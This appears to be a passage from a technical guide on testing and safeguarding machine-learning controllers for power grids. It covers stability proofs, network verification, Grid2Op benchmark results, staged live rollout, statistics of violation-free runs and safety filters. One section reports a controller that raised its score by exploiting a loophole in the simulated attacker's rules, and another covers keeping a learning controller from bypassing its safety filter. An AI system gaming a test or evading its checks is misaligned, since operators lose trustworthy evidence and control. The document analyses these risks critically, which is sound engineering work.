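For frequency control, let ωᵢ be the frequency deviation at generator i and uᵢ(ωᵢ) the extra power that an inverter there absorbs in response. On a simplified grid whose lines lose no power, a suitable energy function changes at the rate

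−Σ ωᵢ × (Dᵢωᵢ + uᵢ(ωᵢ))

where Dᵢ is the natural damping, a positive number. The whole expression is negative as long as each inverter absorbs power when its frequency is high and supplies power when it is low. Training can therefore choose any response curve that passes through zero and always rises. A governor's droop setting is the special case of a straight line.

*Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems* (Cui, 2024) builds neural networks from components that can only form such curves. For comparison, Cui also trained a network without this restriction. Both training runs converged, but the unrestricted controller made the system unstable in a simulation with ten generator buses (connection points). The training results alone gave no reason to reject it. The restricted controller still performed well, with a cost about 11% lower than that of ordinary linear droop.

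Voltage control also needs a bound on how steep the response is. Say that each extra megavar of reactive power an inverter absorbs lowers the local voltage by 0.5%, and that at every step the controller adds k megavars for each percent by which the voltage is too high. Then

next error = (1 − 0.5k) × present error

The error shrinks if k is between 0 and 4. With k = 3, an error of 2% becomes −1% and then 0.5%. With k = 5, it becomes −3% and then 4.5%, and keeps growing. On a street with many inverters, a matrix replaces the 0.5, because each inverter affects its neighbours' voltage as well as its own. Cui derives a slope limit from that matrix and builds it into each inverter's neural network. In simulation, average costs were about 18% lower than with the best linear controller.

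These proofs hold for a model of the grid, which differs from the real grid. The energy function above leaves out losses in the lines. Cui has a separate method for lines with losses, but it guarantees stability only within a region around the operating point. The simple voltage rule assumes that voltage responds in proportion to reactive power and that the matrix relating the two is known, but the Australian trials showed that network companies often have few measurements from their low-voltage networks.

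Delay can also make a controller unstable. If the voltage reading arrives one step late, the largest safe value of k in the example drops from 4 to 2, so k = 3 is no longer safe. Even a valid proof of stability doesn't ensure that the system stays within its limits while it settles. Frequency could fall far enough for relays to cut off consumers before returning smoothly to 50 Hz.

### Proving bounds on a trained network

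*Verification* is done on a neural network after it has been trained. An engineer chooses a set of possible inputs, and a program proves how high or low the network's output can go for any of them. Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough for power grids and that they need mathematical guarantees. Verification can supply some of these guarantees.

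A tiny network shows the method. Its input s is the spare capacity of a transformer, anywhere from 2 to 6 MW, and its output is a charging command:

h₁ = max(0, s − 1)

h₂ = max(0, s − 3)

command = h₁ − h₂

The quickest method uses only the ranges of h₁ and h₂. Since h₁ lies between 1 and 5 and h₂ between 0 and 3, the command must lie between −2 and 5 MW. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the command respects a 4 MW limit. A more exact method considers two cases. When s is below 3, h₂ is zero and the command is s − 1, which is at most 2 MW. When s is 3 or above, the command is exactly 2 MW. The command therefore never exceeds 2 MW, which is within the limit.

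Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so a hundred such units could in principle produce about 10³⁰ cases. Verification programs eliminate most cases early but still struggle with large networks.

A proof about the controller's command alone needs no model of the grid. It assumes only that the real inputs stay inside the chosen set, and a broken sensor can produce readings outside it. A proof that no line will overload also needs the power flow equations, so it holds only as far as those equations and the network data match the real grid.

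Verification may not be worth the effort for a single battery setpoint, because a separate program that rejects anything above 4 MW enforces the same limit. It is more useful for properties that involve several quantities, such as an inverter never supplying reactive power when the voltage is already too high.

### Replaying the past

Testing normally starts with historical replay, in which engineers run the controller on recorded data and look at what it would have commanded. Replay takes few resources and is good for finding crude faults like crashes, wrong units and proposals far outside the permitted range. The data should include the gaps and late readings that the control room had to work with, since a cleaned-up archive makes the test too easy.

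Replay cannot show how the grid would have responded to different commands. Suppose that at six o'clock the old controller charged the battery at 1 MW and the recorded voltage was 2% low. The new controller would have charged it at 4 MW. The voltage might then have been 3% or 6% low, and a relay might have tripped. An engineer has to calculate the result with a network model, which makes the test a simulation that uses historical weather and demand.

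The mismatch grows with time. A single different command would leave the battery with a different amount of energy than the record shows, and every later row would then describe the wrong state. The record also covers only situations that the old controller allowed. If it always kept the battery at least 30% full, years of data contain nothing about running at 12%. Other people also respond to what a controller does. Texan cryptocurrency miners who cut their demand because power was scarce might not have done so if a large fleet of batteries had eased the shortage.

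### Simulated outages and the Grid2Op competitions

A simulator can calculate the effect of any command and disconnect lines without cutting off real customers. The simulator Grid2Op works in five-minute steps, and its test grids range from 5 to 118 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If a line stays overloaded for more than a few steps, the simulator disconnects it, which can overload another. The run ends when the grid can no longer supply all its customers.

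A controller can change the output of power stations, which costs money, or change how the network is connected, which is nearly free. Each substation has two busbars, the heavy conductors that join its equipment, and moving a line from one to the other reroutes power. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 possible rearrangements for a substation that joins four lines, two generators and one group of customers, and a large substation can have more than 65,000.

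In 2019, RTE and its partners began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which has used Grid2Op since 2020. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, which used an earlier simulator, a 14-substation grid and ten secret test scenarios. The winning team combined reinforcement learning with imitation of good examples.

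The 2020 competition was much harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the competition attracted more than 300 participants and tested each controller on 24 separate weeks. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track varied the share of renewable energy. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, and completing a week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for cutting costs. A team from Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06.

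Controllers with those scores still had many blackouts. In the track with the opponent, all the leading controllers failed in the same nine of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the renewables track, the seven unfinished weeks had renewable shares of 27% or 32%, near the top of the 10 to 30% range used in training or just beyond it. *Wanted* (Behr, 2021) reports the organisers' view that such systems fail in some emergencies that people could probably solve.

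Learning also contributed less than a reader of the headlines would expect. The second-placed entry in the renewables track had no learned policy. It scored 49.32 by simulating a list of 200 useful actions and picking one. The top ten teams in both tracks all simulated candidate actions before choosing, including those whose controllers had learned which actions to propose.

The newest results are better on small grids and still mixed on larger ones.

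| Source | Grid | Controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2025 | 14 substations | PPO that acts only when a line is above 95% of its limit | Survived 99% of a month on average |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2025 | 36 substations, with outages | Best of the standard methods tested | 29% of a month |
| Marchesini and colleagues, 2025 | 118 substations, with outages | Best of the standard methods tested | 28% of a month |
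| Zetto and colleagues, 2026 | 14 substations | Neural network with a search through future actions | 98.43% of 28 days |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues, 2026 | 118 substations, with outages | Optimisation and simulation, no learned policy | Completed 189 of 208 weeks |

The 2025 figures come from standard methods with 48 hours of computing time, so a specialised entry should do better. Even so, the method that did almost perfectly on a grid with 14 substations failed on one with 36, so good results on a small grid may not carry over to a larger one.

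*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports effectively solving the 14-substation benchmark, with a survival rate of 98.43%. That is a fair description of the test score, but if the failed runs collapsed halfway through on average, about 3% of the 28-day runs ended in a blackout, or one every two and a half years of operation. The best controller used a simple reward of 1 for each step that the grid kept running and 0 for failure. A controller using a more elaborate reward, which combined costs, overloads and spare capacity, kept the grid running for only a little over half the period.

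The result on 118 substations is more worrying because the controller achieved part of it by exploiting the simulated attacker's rules. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, noticed that the attacker skips its turn whenever one of the lines it could attack in a region is already out of service. Their controller therefore keeps one such line open in each region. In 764 practice runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, keeping these lines open would not stop lightning from striking others, and it would leave less spare capacity for the next failure.

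Krame Kadurha and colleagues found the rule themselves and explained it openly, but a program learning by trial and error could find a similar loophole without anyone realising. A reviewer should therefore check a successful controller's actions as well as its score, and ask whether each recurring action would make sense on the real network.

The team also tried learned components in three places, with little success. A network that proposed actions brought no detectable improvement, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly got worse with training. This is evidence only about those models. But together with the 2020 results, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to replace a search over simulated outcomes with a learned policy.

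Even an excellent Grid2Op score is limited evidence of how a controller would perform on a real network. Marchesini and colleagues point out that the demand and generation data are synthetic and that real transmission systems can have thousands of buses. The simulated opponent also causes only some of the possible outages, whereas N-1 planning requires the grid to survive every one. A test can also be too short to show whether a controller leaves the grid in a poor position for the following evening. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) stops each run after 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at the usual five minutes a step.

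An owner preparing a battery for service can apply the same approach on a smaller scale. The simulation should include the loss of one of a pair of transformers, a frozen meter, a failed communication link and a three-hour evening peak. It should also combine these events, because a storm can cause several at once.

### Real hardware, shadow mode and live gates

A simulation usually assumes that the device follows its setpoint. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing uses the real device instead. Engineers connect the real control computer, and sometimes the real inverter, to a simulator that calculates the grid's behaviour in real time. The simulator sends the hardware the voltages and currents it would measure on site, the hardware responds, and the simulator calculates how that response affects the grid.

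This test reveals mundane errors. One program may use a positive number for charging and another for discharging, or an inverter that takes commands in kilowatts may receive them in megawatts. The test also measures the actual delay between measurement and response, which can be long enough to invalidate a stability proof, as in the voltage example. The instant drop in exports that Energy Queensland found in its laboratory was an equipment fault, so retraining would not have fixed it.

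The same software can behave differently on another computer. After each network change in local runs, the controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built recalculated how power would shift. On the competition's platform, the same code kept using the figures for the initial network, because the platform never updated the part of the program that the code read from. A control room could easily have the same mismatch if its copy of the network model is out of date.

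In *shadow mode*, the learning controller runs on live data and records its proposals while the existing controller operates the equipment. Engineers can then see whether data arrive on time, how often the proposals fall outside the permitted range, and where the two controllers disagree most. They should investigate each large disagreement, because the learning controller may have found a better action or misread a meter.

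Shadow mode, like replay, does not show the consequences of the learning controller's proposals, because the existing controller still decides how much energy the battery holds. The learning controller may propose selling energy every afternoon for two months without the test ever including the empty battery that would have resulted. Running a simulated battery that follows the proposals alongside the real one helps, but the result then again depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

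Only live operation shows how the equipment and the grid respond. It should start with a range of permitted commands so small that even the worst one is harmless. The owner then widens the range at *gates*, which are conditions agreed in advance for moving to the next stage. The gates for the 10 MW battery might look like this, with illustrative amounts and periods.

| Stage | Permitted range | Time before the next gate | Conditions for passing |
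|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No commands reach the inverter | Eight weeks, including a cold spell | Data arrive on time; engineers can explain every large disagreement |
| Small live range | 0.5 MW either way, only while staff are watching | Twenty working days | An independent meter confirms the output; the fallback controller takes over in every rehearsal |
| Wider live range | 2 MW either way, at all hours | Three months, including a line outage | No operating limit broken; forecast errors exceed the margin no more often than planned |
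| Full range | As calculated from the operating limits | No end date | Return to an earlier stage after a violation or a software update |

The conditions for passing must be written down before the results come in, or a team that is running late will find reasons to pass the controller. Someone outside the project team should decide whether the conditions have been met. Several of the test periods require a particular event as well as a set length of time, because eight weeks of mild weather provide little evidence of how the controller would perform in a freeze.

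The control-room staff need to agree too. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that such staff require a new tool to be accurate enough to earn their trust, to be available around the clock, and to let them take manual control if it malfunctions. Rehearsing that takeover during the small live stage is much less risky than discovering a problem at 10 MW.

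Success at 0.5 MW is weak evidence that the controller will succeed at 10 MW, because a 0.5 MW change is only 2.5% of the transformer's rating and its effect on the voltage may be hidden by ordinary fluctuations. Before each increase in the limit, engineers can make a few planned changes in output at the new size, with staff present, and compare the measured voltage with the model's prediction. If the two differ, they should correct the model and repeat the simulations that relied on it.

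### What a run without violations proves

The small live stage in the table lasts twenty working days. If each day independently has the same chance p of a violation, the probability of twenty days without one is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 14%. Twenty days without a violation therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 14%, or one day in seven.

For n clean trials, the highest rate that remains plausible is

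p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Independent trials without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At one trial a day, reaching the last row takes more than eight years. Even then, a rate of 0.1% a day would mean a violation about every three years, which may be tolerable for a slight overload but not for a blackout.

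Neighbouring five-minute intervals are nearly the same test repeated. As with forecast errors, conditions barely change in five minutes, so a controller that coped at 6:00 was very likely to cope at 6:05. Treating each of the 8,640 intervals in a thirty-day month as a separate trial therefore overstates the evidence, because it seems to prove a failure rate below 0.035%.

A standard formula gives a feel for how much this matters. If the correlation between neighbouring intervals is ρ and fades steadily with distance, n intervals carry about as much information about an average as

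n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, the month's 8,640 intervals are worth about 220, and the highest plausible rate rises from 0.035% to about 1.4%. Even this is generous if violations happen mainly in storms. A month with one storm is then a single trial, and the first row of the table applies.

Testing more batteries doesn't solve the problem. A hundred batteries running for thirty days don't provide 3,000 independent trials, because one mistake in their shared model could appear at all of them in the same hour.

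Simulation can supply thousands of trials. In *Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery*, Verzi, Guttromson and Sorensen (2022) used up to 1,000 random starting points to test programs that bring a damaged grid back within its limits. Trials with randomly drawn starting points are independent, but the resulting violation rate applies only to the simulated grid. If the simulator leaves out icing on wind turbines, even a million runs without a violation won't show how the controller handles icing.

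Trials used to choose the controller don't count as fresh evidence either. During development, Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the same 208 test weeks. The final test used a separate 208 weeks that the organisers had kept back, and the controller failed in 19 of them. Assuming the weeks are independent, the true failure rate on such weeks is probably between 6 and 14%. In the 2020 competition, one team scored ten points lower on the hidden scenarios than on the practice ones because it had tuned its controller too closely to the practice set.

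The count of clean operating time also starts again when the controller changes. A retrained model may behave differently in conditions that the old one handled well, so two clean years with the previous version don't carry over. The owner can rerun the replay and simulation tests overnight, but the new version should go back to shadow mode or a small live range before it gets the full range.

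## Checking each command before it is carried out

Testing cannot rule out every violation, so each command that the learning controller issues in service needs to be checked. A *safety filter* is a separate program that takes the proposed command and the latest measurements, then passes, alters or rejects the command before anything reaches the equipment.

Because the filter is separate from the learning controller, engineers can retrain the controller without changing the filter. A simple filter is also short enough for an engineer to read line by line. But the filter has to represent the equipment and the network correctly. The main kinds of filter differ in how much they represent, from a pair of fixed numbers to a forecast of the next hour.

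### Clipping to fixed bounds

The simplest filter replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest bound:

command sent = min(upper bound, max(lower bound, proposed command))

The 10 MW battery on its 20 MW transformer receives one command a minute. It is charging at 1 MW when the learning controller proposes charging at 7 MW. After margins, the transformer has room for 4 MW of charging. The ramp limit of 2 MW a minute allows anything from 1 MW of discharging to 3 MW of charging. The filter sends a command to charge at 3 MW, the lowest of the charging limits.

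*Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) clips storage commands in much the same way for industrial microgrids. It sets the bounds using the power rating, the stored energy, the conversion efficiency and how long the command will apply.

Clipping a command to its limit can hide a fault. Cutting 7 MW to 3 MW is reasonable, but a proposal of 7,000 MW probably comes from a mix-up of units, in which case 3 MW would be an arbitrary choice. The filter should reject values that far out and hand over to the fallback controller. It also needs to handle missing values, which may arrive as the special value "not a number" (NaN). In most programming languages, any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so a check written as "if the command is above the limit, send the limit" lets NaN through. Tests of the filter should include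 this case.

### The nearest permitted command

Separate bounds stop working when devices share a limit. Suppose two batteries share the transformer's 4 MW of room, and the learning controller proposes 5 MW of charging for one and 3 MW for the other. Capping each at 4 MW would still allow 7 MW in total. A filter can instead look for the permitted pair of commands closest to the proposed pair:

minimise (u₁ − p₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²

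subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4 and each battery's own limits

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proposed commands, and u₁ and u₂ are the ones the filter sends. The solution lowers each command by 2 MW, to 3 MW and 1 MW. If the proposed commands already meet every limit, the filter sends them unchanged. A small industrial computer can solve a problem of this size in milliseconds.

The formula measures closeness in megawatts, which may not be what the owner cares about. If the second battery is nearly empty and has an evening commitment, it would be better to take more of the cut from the first. The engineer can do this by giving the second battery's term a larger weight.

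*STEMS* (2025), a control method for buildings with batteries, uses a filter that checks each proposed action and, if the check fails, looks for the closest safe one. If it finds none, it takes emergency measures such as stopping battery charging and cutting heating and cooling power. Every optimising filter needs a fallback like this, because an optimisation with no solution returns an error instead of a setpoint.

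Some filters contain learned models. In *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a neural network scores whether a storage command would leave the converter and the grid stable together. If the score is too low, the program searches between the proposed operating point and points it already counts as stable. This may cover an effect that no simple formula captures. But it also leaves the owner with a second network that nobody can interpret, so that network needs fixed bounds as a backup.

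### When the limits conflict

The battery is now charging at 3 MW, and the forecast load rises from 14 to 19 MW. At that load, as calculated earlier, the margins require the battery to discharge at least 1 MW. The ramp limit allows a change of only 2 MW, so the battery must keep charging at 1 MW or more. No command satisfies both limits. A clipping program would send whichever bound it applied last, so the order of two lines of code would determine which limit is broken, without anyone having discussed that choice. The emergency step in *STEMS* wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because stopping the charging still leaves the battery 1 MW short of what the margins require.

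The limits therefore need a stated order of priority. European law already contains one for power stations. The EU's connection code for generators, published on EUR-Lex, requires owners of all but the smallest units to rank their protection and control devices in this order, from highest to lowest:

1. protection of the network and the generator
2. synthetic inertia (a fast response that imitates a spinning machine), where it applies
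3. frequency control
4. power restriction
5. limits on the rate of change of power

Under this ranking, a cap on power takes priority over a ramp limit, so the battery would go straight to discharging at 1 MW. Frequency control takes priority over both, so a filter should not block the inverter's own response to a fall in frequency.

The code was written for generation, and its extension to batteries is still in progress. *Recommendation 03 2023 Annex 1 NC RfG* (2023), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, proposes applying the same requirements to storage unless the text states otherwise. The European Commission based its draft largely on that proposal and held a consultation on it from 8 July to 25 August 2026, according to VDE FNN's *Reinstate established deadlines for the national implementation of the NC RfG 2.0*.

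An owner can do a little better by ranking the transformer's rating above the ramp limit and the margins below it. The filter then sends a command to charge at 1 MW. For one minute the transformer is forecast to carry 20 MW, exactly its rating, with no margin left. A minute later the battery can be discharging at 1 MW. If the forecast had risen to 20 MW even without the battery, any charging would exceed the rating, so the filter would break the ramp limit to cut charging to zero. This ranking suits a transformer, which can tolerate a brief overload. If the equipment trips within seconds of an overload, the margins should also rank above the ramp limit.

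A filter that uses optimisation can express the order through penalties. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe *soft constraints*, which let the program exceed a limit at a price. The price needs careful choice. Suppose the learning controller is still proposing 7 MW, and the filter minimises

(u − 7)² + w × (MW beyond the transformer limit)² + w × (MW beyond the ramp limit)²

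With w = 1, the answer is 3 MW of charging, which would put 22 MW through the transformer, because staying near the proposal counts as much as the transformer limit. With w = 1,000, the answer is almost zero, which breaks both limits by about 1 MW. Squared penalties tend to split a violation between limits in this way. Penalties proportional to the excess, with a much larger weight on the transformer, give the strict ranking, and the command becomes 1 MW of discharging. Schoellig and colleagues add that in well-behaved (convex) problems, a large enough proportional penalty also ensures that the program breaks a limit only when no command satisfies them all.

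### Simulating the next step

A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so the filter can't adjust an unsafe switching command to the nearest permitted value. It can instead simulate the power flow that each proposed command would produce and reject any command that would overload a line.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026), Malik tested this idea on the simulator Grid2Op. A neural network proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line. The filter simulates one step ahead and rejects the proposal if any line would exceed a loading threshold. Malik compared a flat controller, which picks actions directly, with a hierarchical one, whose upper layer proposes goals for the grid's layout. In the table, a loading of 1 means a line is at its thermal limit.

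| Test | Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Average rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Flat, no filter | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not reported |
| Small grid, normal conditions | Flat, with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Small grid, line outage | Flat, no filter | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Flat, with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
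| Small grid, line outage | Hierarchical, with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat, no filter | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Filter without the hierarchy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, no filter | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the filter helped the flat controller last about three times as long. But an average peak of 1.14 means that lines still went well over their limits, which the filter is meant to prevent. This is probably because the filter rejects bad actions without supplying good ones. If the outage has overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded, and disconnecting another line will often make matters worse.

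The hierarchical controller did much better, but the filter rejected only one of its proposals in every four runs, so most of the improvement presumably came from the controller. Malik does not report any runs of the hierarchical controller without the filter after an outage on the small grid, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The appendix also describes the lower layer of the hierarchy as the filter, so it is hard to tell how this controller differs from the flat one with a filter.

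On the large grid, every version lasted the full 200 steps, including the flat controller with no filter, so survival there is not evidence for the filter. The flat controller's peak loading was also slightly lower without the filter than with it.

The samples were small too. Malik ran 20 episodes for the outage tests and, going by the paper's stated default, five for the comparison on the large grid. By the formula for clean trials, 20 completed runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and five with up to 45%. The write-up is also inconsistent. The threshold is 1.0 in one passage and 0.98 in another, and a rejected action is sometimes replaced by the closest safe action and sometimes by no action. The large grid has 118 buses but only 59 lines, too few to connect them. I would treat the study as an illustration of the design, not a measurement of how well it works.

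A utility copying the design for a transmission network would also need to extend the filter to simulate the loss of each line. Malik's filter checks whether lines would be within their limits after the action, but it doesn't check the N-1 criterion, so it would pass the earlier example of two parallel lines at 70% of their rating.

### Control barrier functions

A range check can allow a command that is harmless now but leaves too little margin to stop in time. In the earlier example, the battery could discharge at 5.4 MW for five minutes before reaching its energy floor, but it would then fall below the floor while ramping down.

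A *control barrier function* prevents this by slowing the approach to a limit. It is a quantity, b, that is positive inside the limit and zero at the edge. At each step, the filter requires

b at the next step ≥ (1 − α) × b now

where α is a number between 0 and 1. For the battery, b can be the stored energy above the floor. If α is 0.2 and each step lasts five minutes, the battery may use at most a fifth of its remaining energy above the floor in any step. With 2 MWh to spare, that is 0.4 MWh, or about 4.6 MW of output. With 15 MWh stored, the limit is about 1.1 MW instead of 5.4. The discharge tapers off by at most 2 MW every five minutes, well within the ramp limit, and the battery never quite reaches the floor. The price is that the last of the usable energy comes out slowly. Setting α to 1 would bring back the plain energy limit.

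The same method can work on quantities that change much faster. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) adds such a filter to inverters' ordinary frequency response, which follows written rules. Each inverter measures its local frequency and how fast that frequency is changing, and supplies extra power as the frequency nears the limit. The inverters don't need to communicate. In a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus test grid, 525 MW of extra load appeared suddenly at three points. Frequency at several inverters fell more than 0.07 Hz below its nominal value without the filters, but stayed within that band when they were added.

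The filters failed in two situations. When Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese limited the inverters' power, the corrections at two connection points hit that limit, and the frequency at one of them fell out of the band. The filters also failed when they reacted too slowly. There were no violations when the filter's time constant, which is roughly its reaction time, was at most about 0.012 seconds. Above that, violations appeared and grew. They began at a shorter time constant and grew faster in the detailed model than in the simplified model used to design the filter, so testing only on the simplified model would have overestimated the safe delay.

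Fast filters also depend on clean measurements. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change directly from an inverter's frequency estimate can amplify measurement noise. As a proposal for research, it also suggests putting a barrier filter on the automatic commands that restore grid frequency, to keep the flow on transmission lines within limits.

### Predictive filters

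The conflict between the ramp limit and the transformer arose because the filter had let the battery charge at 3 MW just before the load rose. A *predictive filter* passes a command only if a safe path leads on from it:

minimise (u₀ − p)²

subject to a sequence u₀, u₁, … that keeps every predicted step within the limits and ends in a state where a simple controller can stay within them

The filter sends only u₀, then repeats the calculation at the next step. Suppose the forecast had shown the load reaching 19 MW one minute later. The battery would have to be discharging at 1 MW by then, and its power can change by only 2 MW in a minute, so it could charge at no more than 1 MW now. The filter would have sent 1 MW instead of 3, avoiding the conflict. Looking ahead would not have helped if the forecast had missed the rise.

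Predictive filters suit batteries because they can handle limits that change during operation. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) claims this as an advantage over barrier functions. The paper is about a construction vehicle, but a battery's charging limit also changes with every load forecast. The paper also says that safety holds only with respect to the prediction model.

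In theory, a predictive filter that starts with a safe path will always have one, because it can follow the rest of the last path it found. This requires a correct model and a final state in which the system can remain. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how a filter can lose its safe path. They added errors to the commands for a simulated cart balancing a pole. At the highest error level, the standard predictive filter found no permitted command. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the filter's short horizon, which let the cart drift into states from which no later command could recover it. The filter also used a linear model of a non-linear system, but this mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, because the filter failed on a simpler linear system too.

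Their own filter, which learns its limits through reinforcement learning, had no violations in the same tests and needed far less computing. They call it model-free, and it can be trained without a model, but their method of proving it safe uses a linear model of the system. An owner without a good model of the network could therefore train the filter but not prove it safe this way.

A variant that needs less computation simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for a path. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as *model predictive shielding*. The proposed command passes if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. The result depends heavily on the backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such filters evaluate the main controller short-sightedly, through the backup manoeuvre. If the battery's backup is to ramp its power to zero, the filter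 will reject charging before any load peak that requires the battery to discharge, even when the learning controller would have switched to discharging in time.

### What filters miss

Every filter checks commands against a model of the physical system, and that model can be wrong. In the earlier house example, if the supply wires have a resistance of 0.6 ohms instead of the assumed 0.4, the permitted exports raise the voltage by 15 volts instead of 10, and the filter keeps allowing them. A network model can also become outdated overnight if a repair crew moves a street onto a different transformer. The filter should therefore record its prediction for each command and compare it with the meter readings that follow. CISA and its partner agencies list process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in operational technology, and a filter's model can drift in the same way.

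Stale measurements are just as dangerous. If a load meter freezes at 14 MW while the real load climbs to 18 MW, the filter allows 4 MW of charging and the transformer carries 22 MW. One remedy is to widen the margin with the age of the reading:

extra margin = age of the reading × fastest likely change in load

If the load can change by 0.5 MW a minute, a reading four minutes old needs an extra 2 MW of safety margin, which cuts the charging limit from 4 MW to 2 MW. Beyond a certain age, the filter should stop using the reading and hand control to the fallback controller. Some meters send an old value with a fresh time stamp, so the program should also look for readings that haven't changed for an implausibly long time.

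A filter can miss harm that builds up slowly over many commands, each harmless on its own. A transformer may tolerate a 5% overload for five minutes but not for six hours, yet a filter that looks only five minutes ahead will pass all 72 commands, one every five minutes. Similarly, a battery can sell energy all afternoon and run out during a long evening peak without breaking any limit. Looking further ahead helps only as far as the forecast is reliable. It is often simpler to limit the slow effect directly, for example by capping a running estimate of the transformer's temperature or by setting a minimum level of stored energy that rises towards evening.

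Filters can also cause odd behaviour. A controller designed without regard to the filter may repeatedly issue commands that the filter rejects, making the equipment jerk back and forth. Even without jerking, if the filter changes a battery's commands half the time, the battery is no longer following the strategy that engineers tested. A rising share of altered commands is one sign that it may be time to switch off the learning controller.

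### Training with the filter in place

A filter need not make a learning controller perform worse, though many engineers expect it to because it takes away some of the controller's options. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the controller trains with the filter on and the same filter stays in place afterwards, the best policy it can learn performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

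A perfect filter passes every safe action and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. It therefore allows all safe behaviour and nothing else, so the best behaviour possible with the filter is also the best safe behaviour. The training program can treat the filter as part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods that converge without the filter still converge with it.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

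- A perfect filter exists, which intervenes only when an action would lead out of the largest set of states from which safety is possible.
- The system's dynamics and the rewards don't change over time.
- Training always starts from a safe state.
- The rewards are bounded.

A battery on a real network easily meets the theorem's last two conditions. The first is much harder to meet, because a real filter includes margins for errors in forecasts and meter readings. When the forecast and the meters are accurate, the 4 MW charging limit blocks up to 2 MW that the transformer could have carried, and the owner loses money that the theorem leaves out. Networks and prices also change, although a designer can account for predictable changes by giving the controller the time of day and the forecast as inputs. The theorem does not cover how long training takes.

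Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car robot with two tasks, repeating each training run with five random seeds. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before passing each action, and the car had no violations during training. Another relied on a learned estimate of which states were safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than training with no filter or with a budget for violations. Under both filters, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the alternatives. The tests don't resemble a power network, but they suggest that an imperfect filter doesn't ruin the learning.

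A controller trained with the filter in place may never learn where the limits are. If the filter always turns a proposal of 7 MW into 3 MW without penalizing the controller, nothing in training discourages it from proposing 7 MW. Removing the filter later, or letting commands through when the filter crashes, would then be more dangerous than with a controller that had trained without one. The system should therefore let a command reach the inverter only if the filter has approved it. A designer can also penalize the controller slightly for each intervention, which makes its proposals more sensible but gives up the exact guarantee.

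### Write access, on-site checks and protection

A filter doesn't work if the learning controller can bypass it. CISA and its partners list bypasses of safety processes as another risk of AI in operational technology. The learning controller's account should only be able to send proposals to the filter. Only the filter should hold the credentials for the inverter, and those should give access only to the power target. Neither program should be able to change the filter's limits. An engineer can test the learning controller's access by logging in with its account and trying to write to each device.

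A second check should run at the site, on the inverter's own control unit or a small computer next to it. It catches commands garbled by a network fault, sent by an attacker, or let through by a bad update to the central filter. Google's cooling controller for data centres used two such layers, one in the cloud and one on site. For the battery, the on-site check can be very simple, with fixed limits on power and ramp rate, an expiry time for each command, and a rule that reduces charging whenever the measured flow through the transformer exceeds 20 MW.

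An on-site check that uses a measurement instead of the load forecast can catch bad commands that a central filter misses because the forecast is wrong. Suppose the central filter misses one bad command in 1,000 and the on-site check misses one in 100. If they fail independently, one bad command in 100,000 gets through both. But if both calculate the charging limit from the same load forecast, a wrong forecast makes both fail, and the second check adds almost no protection against that kind of error. A reviewer should ask which inputs, software and staff the two checks share.

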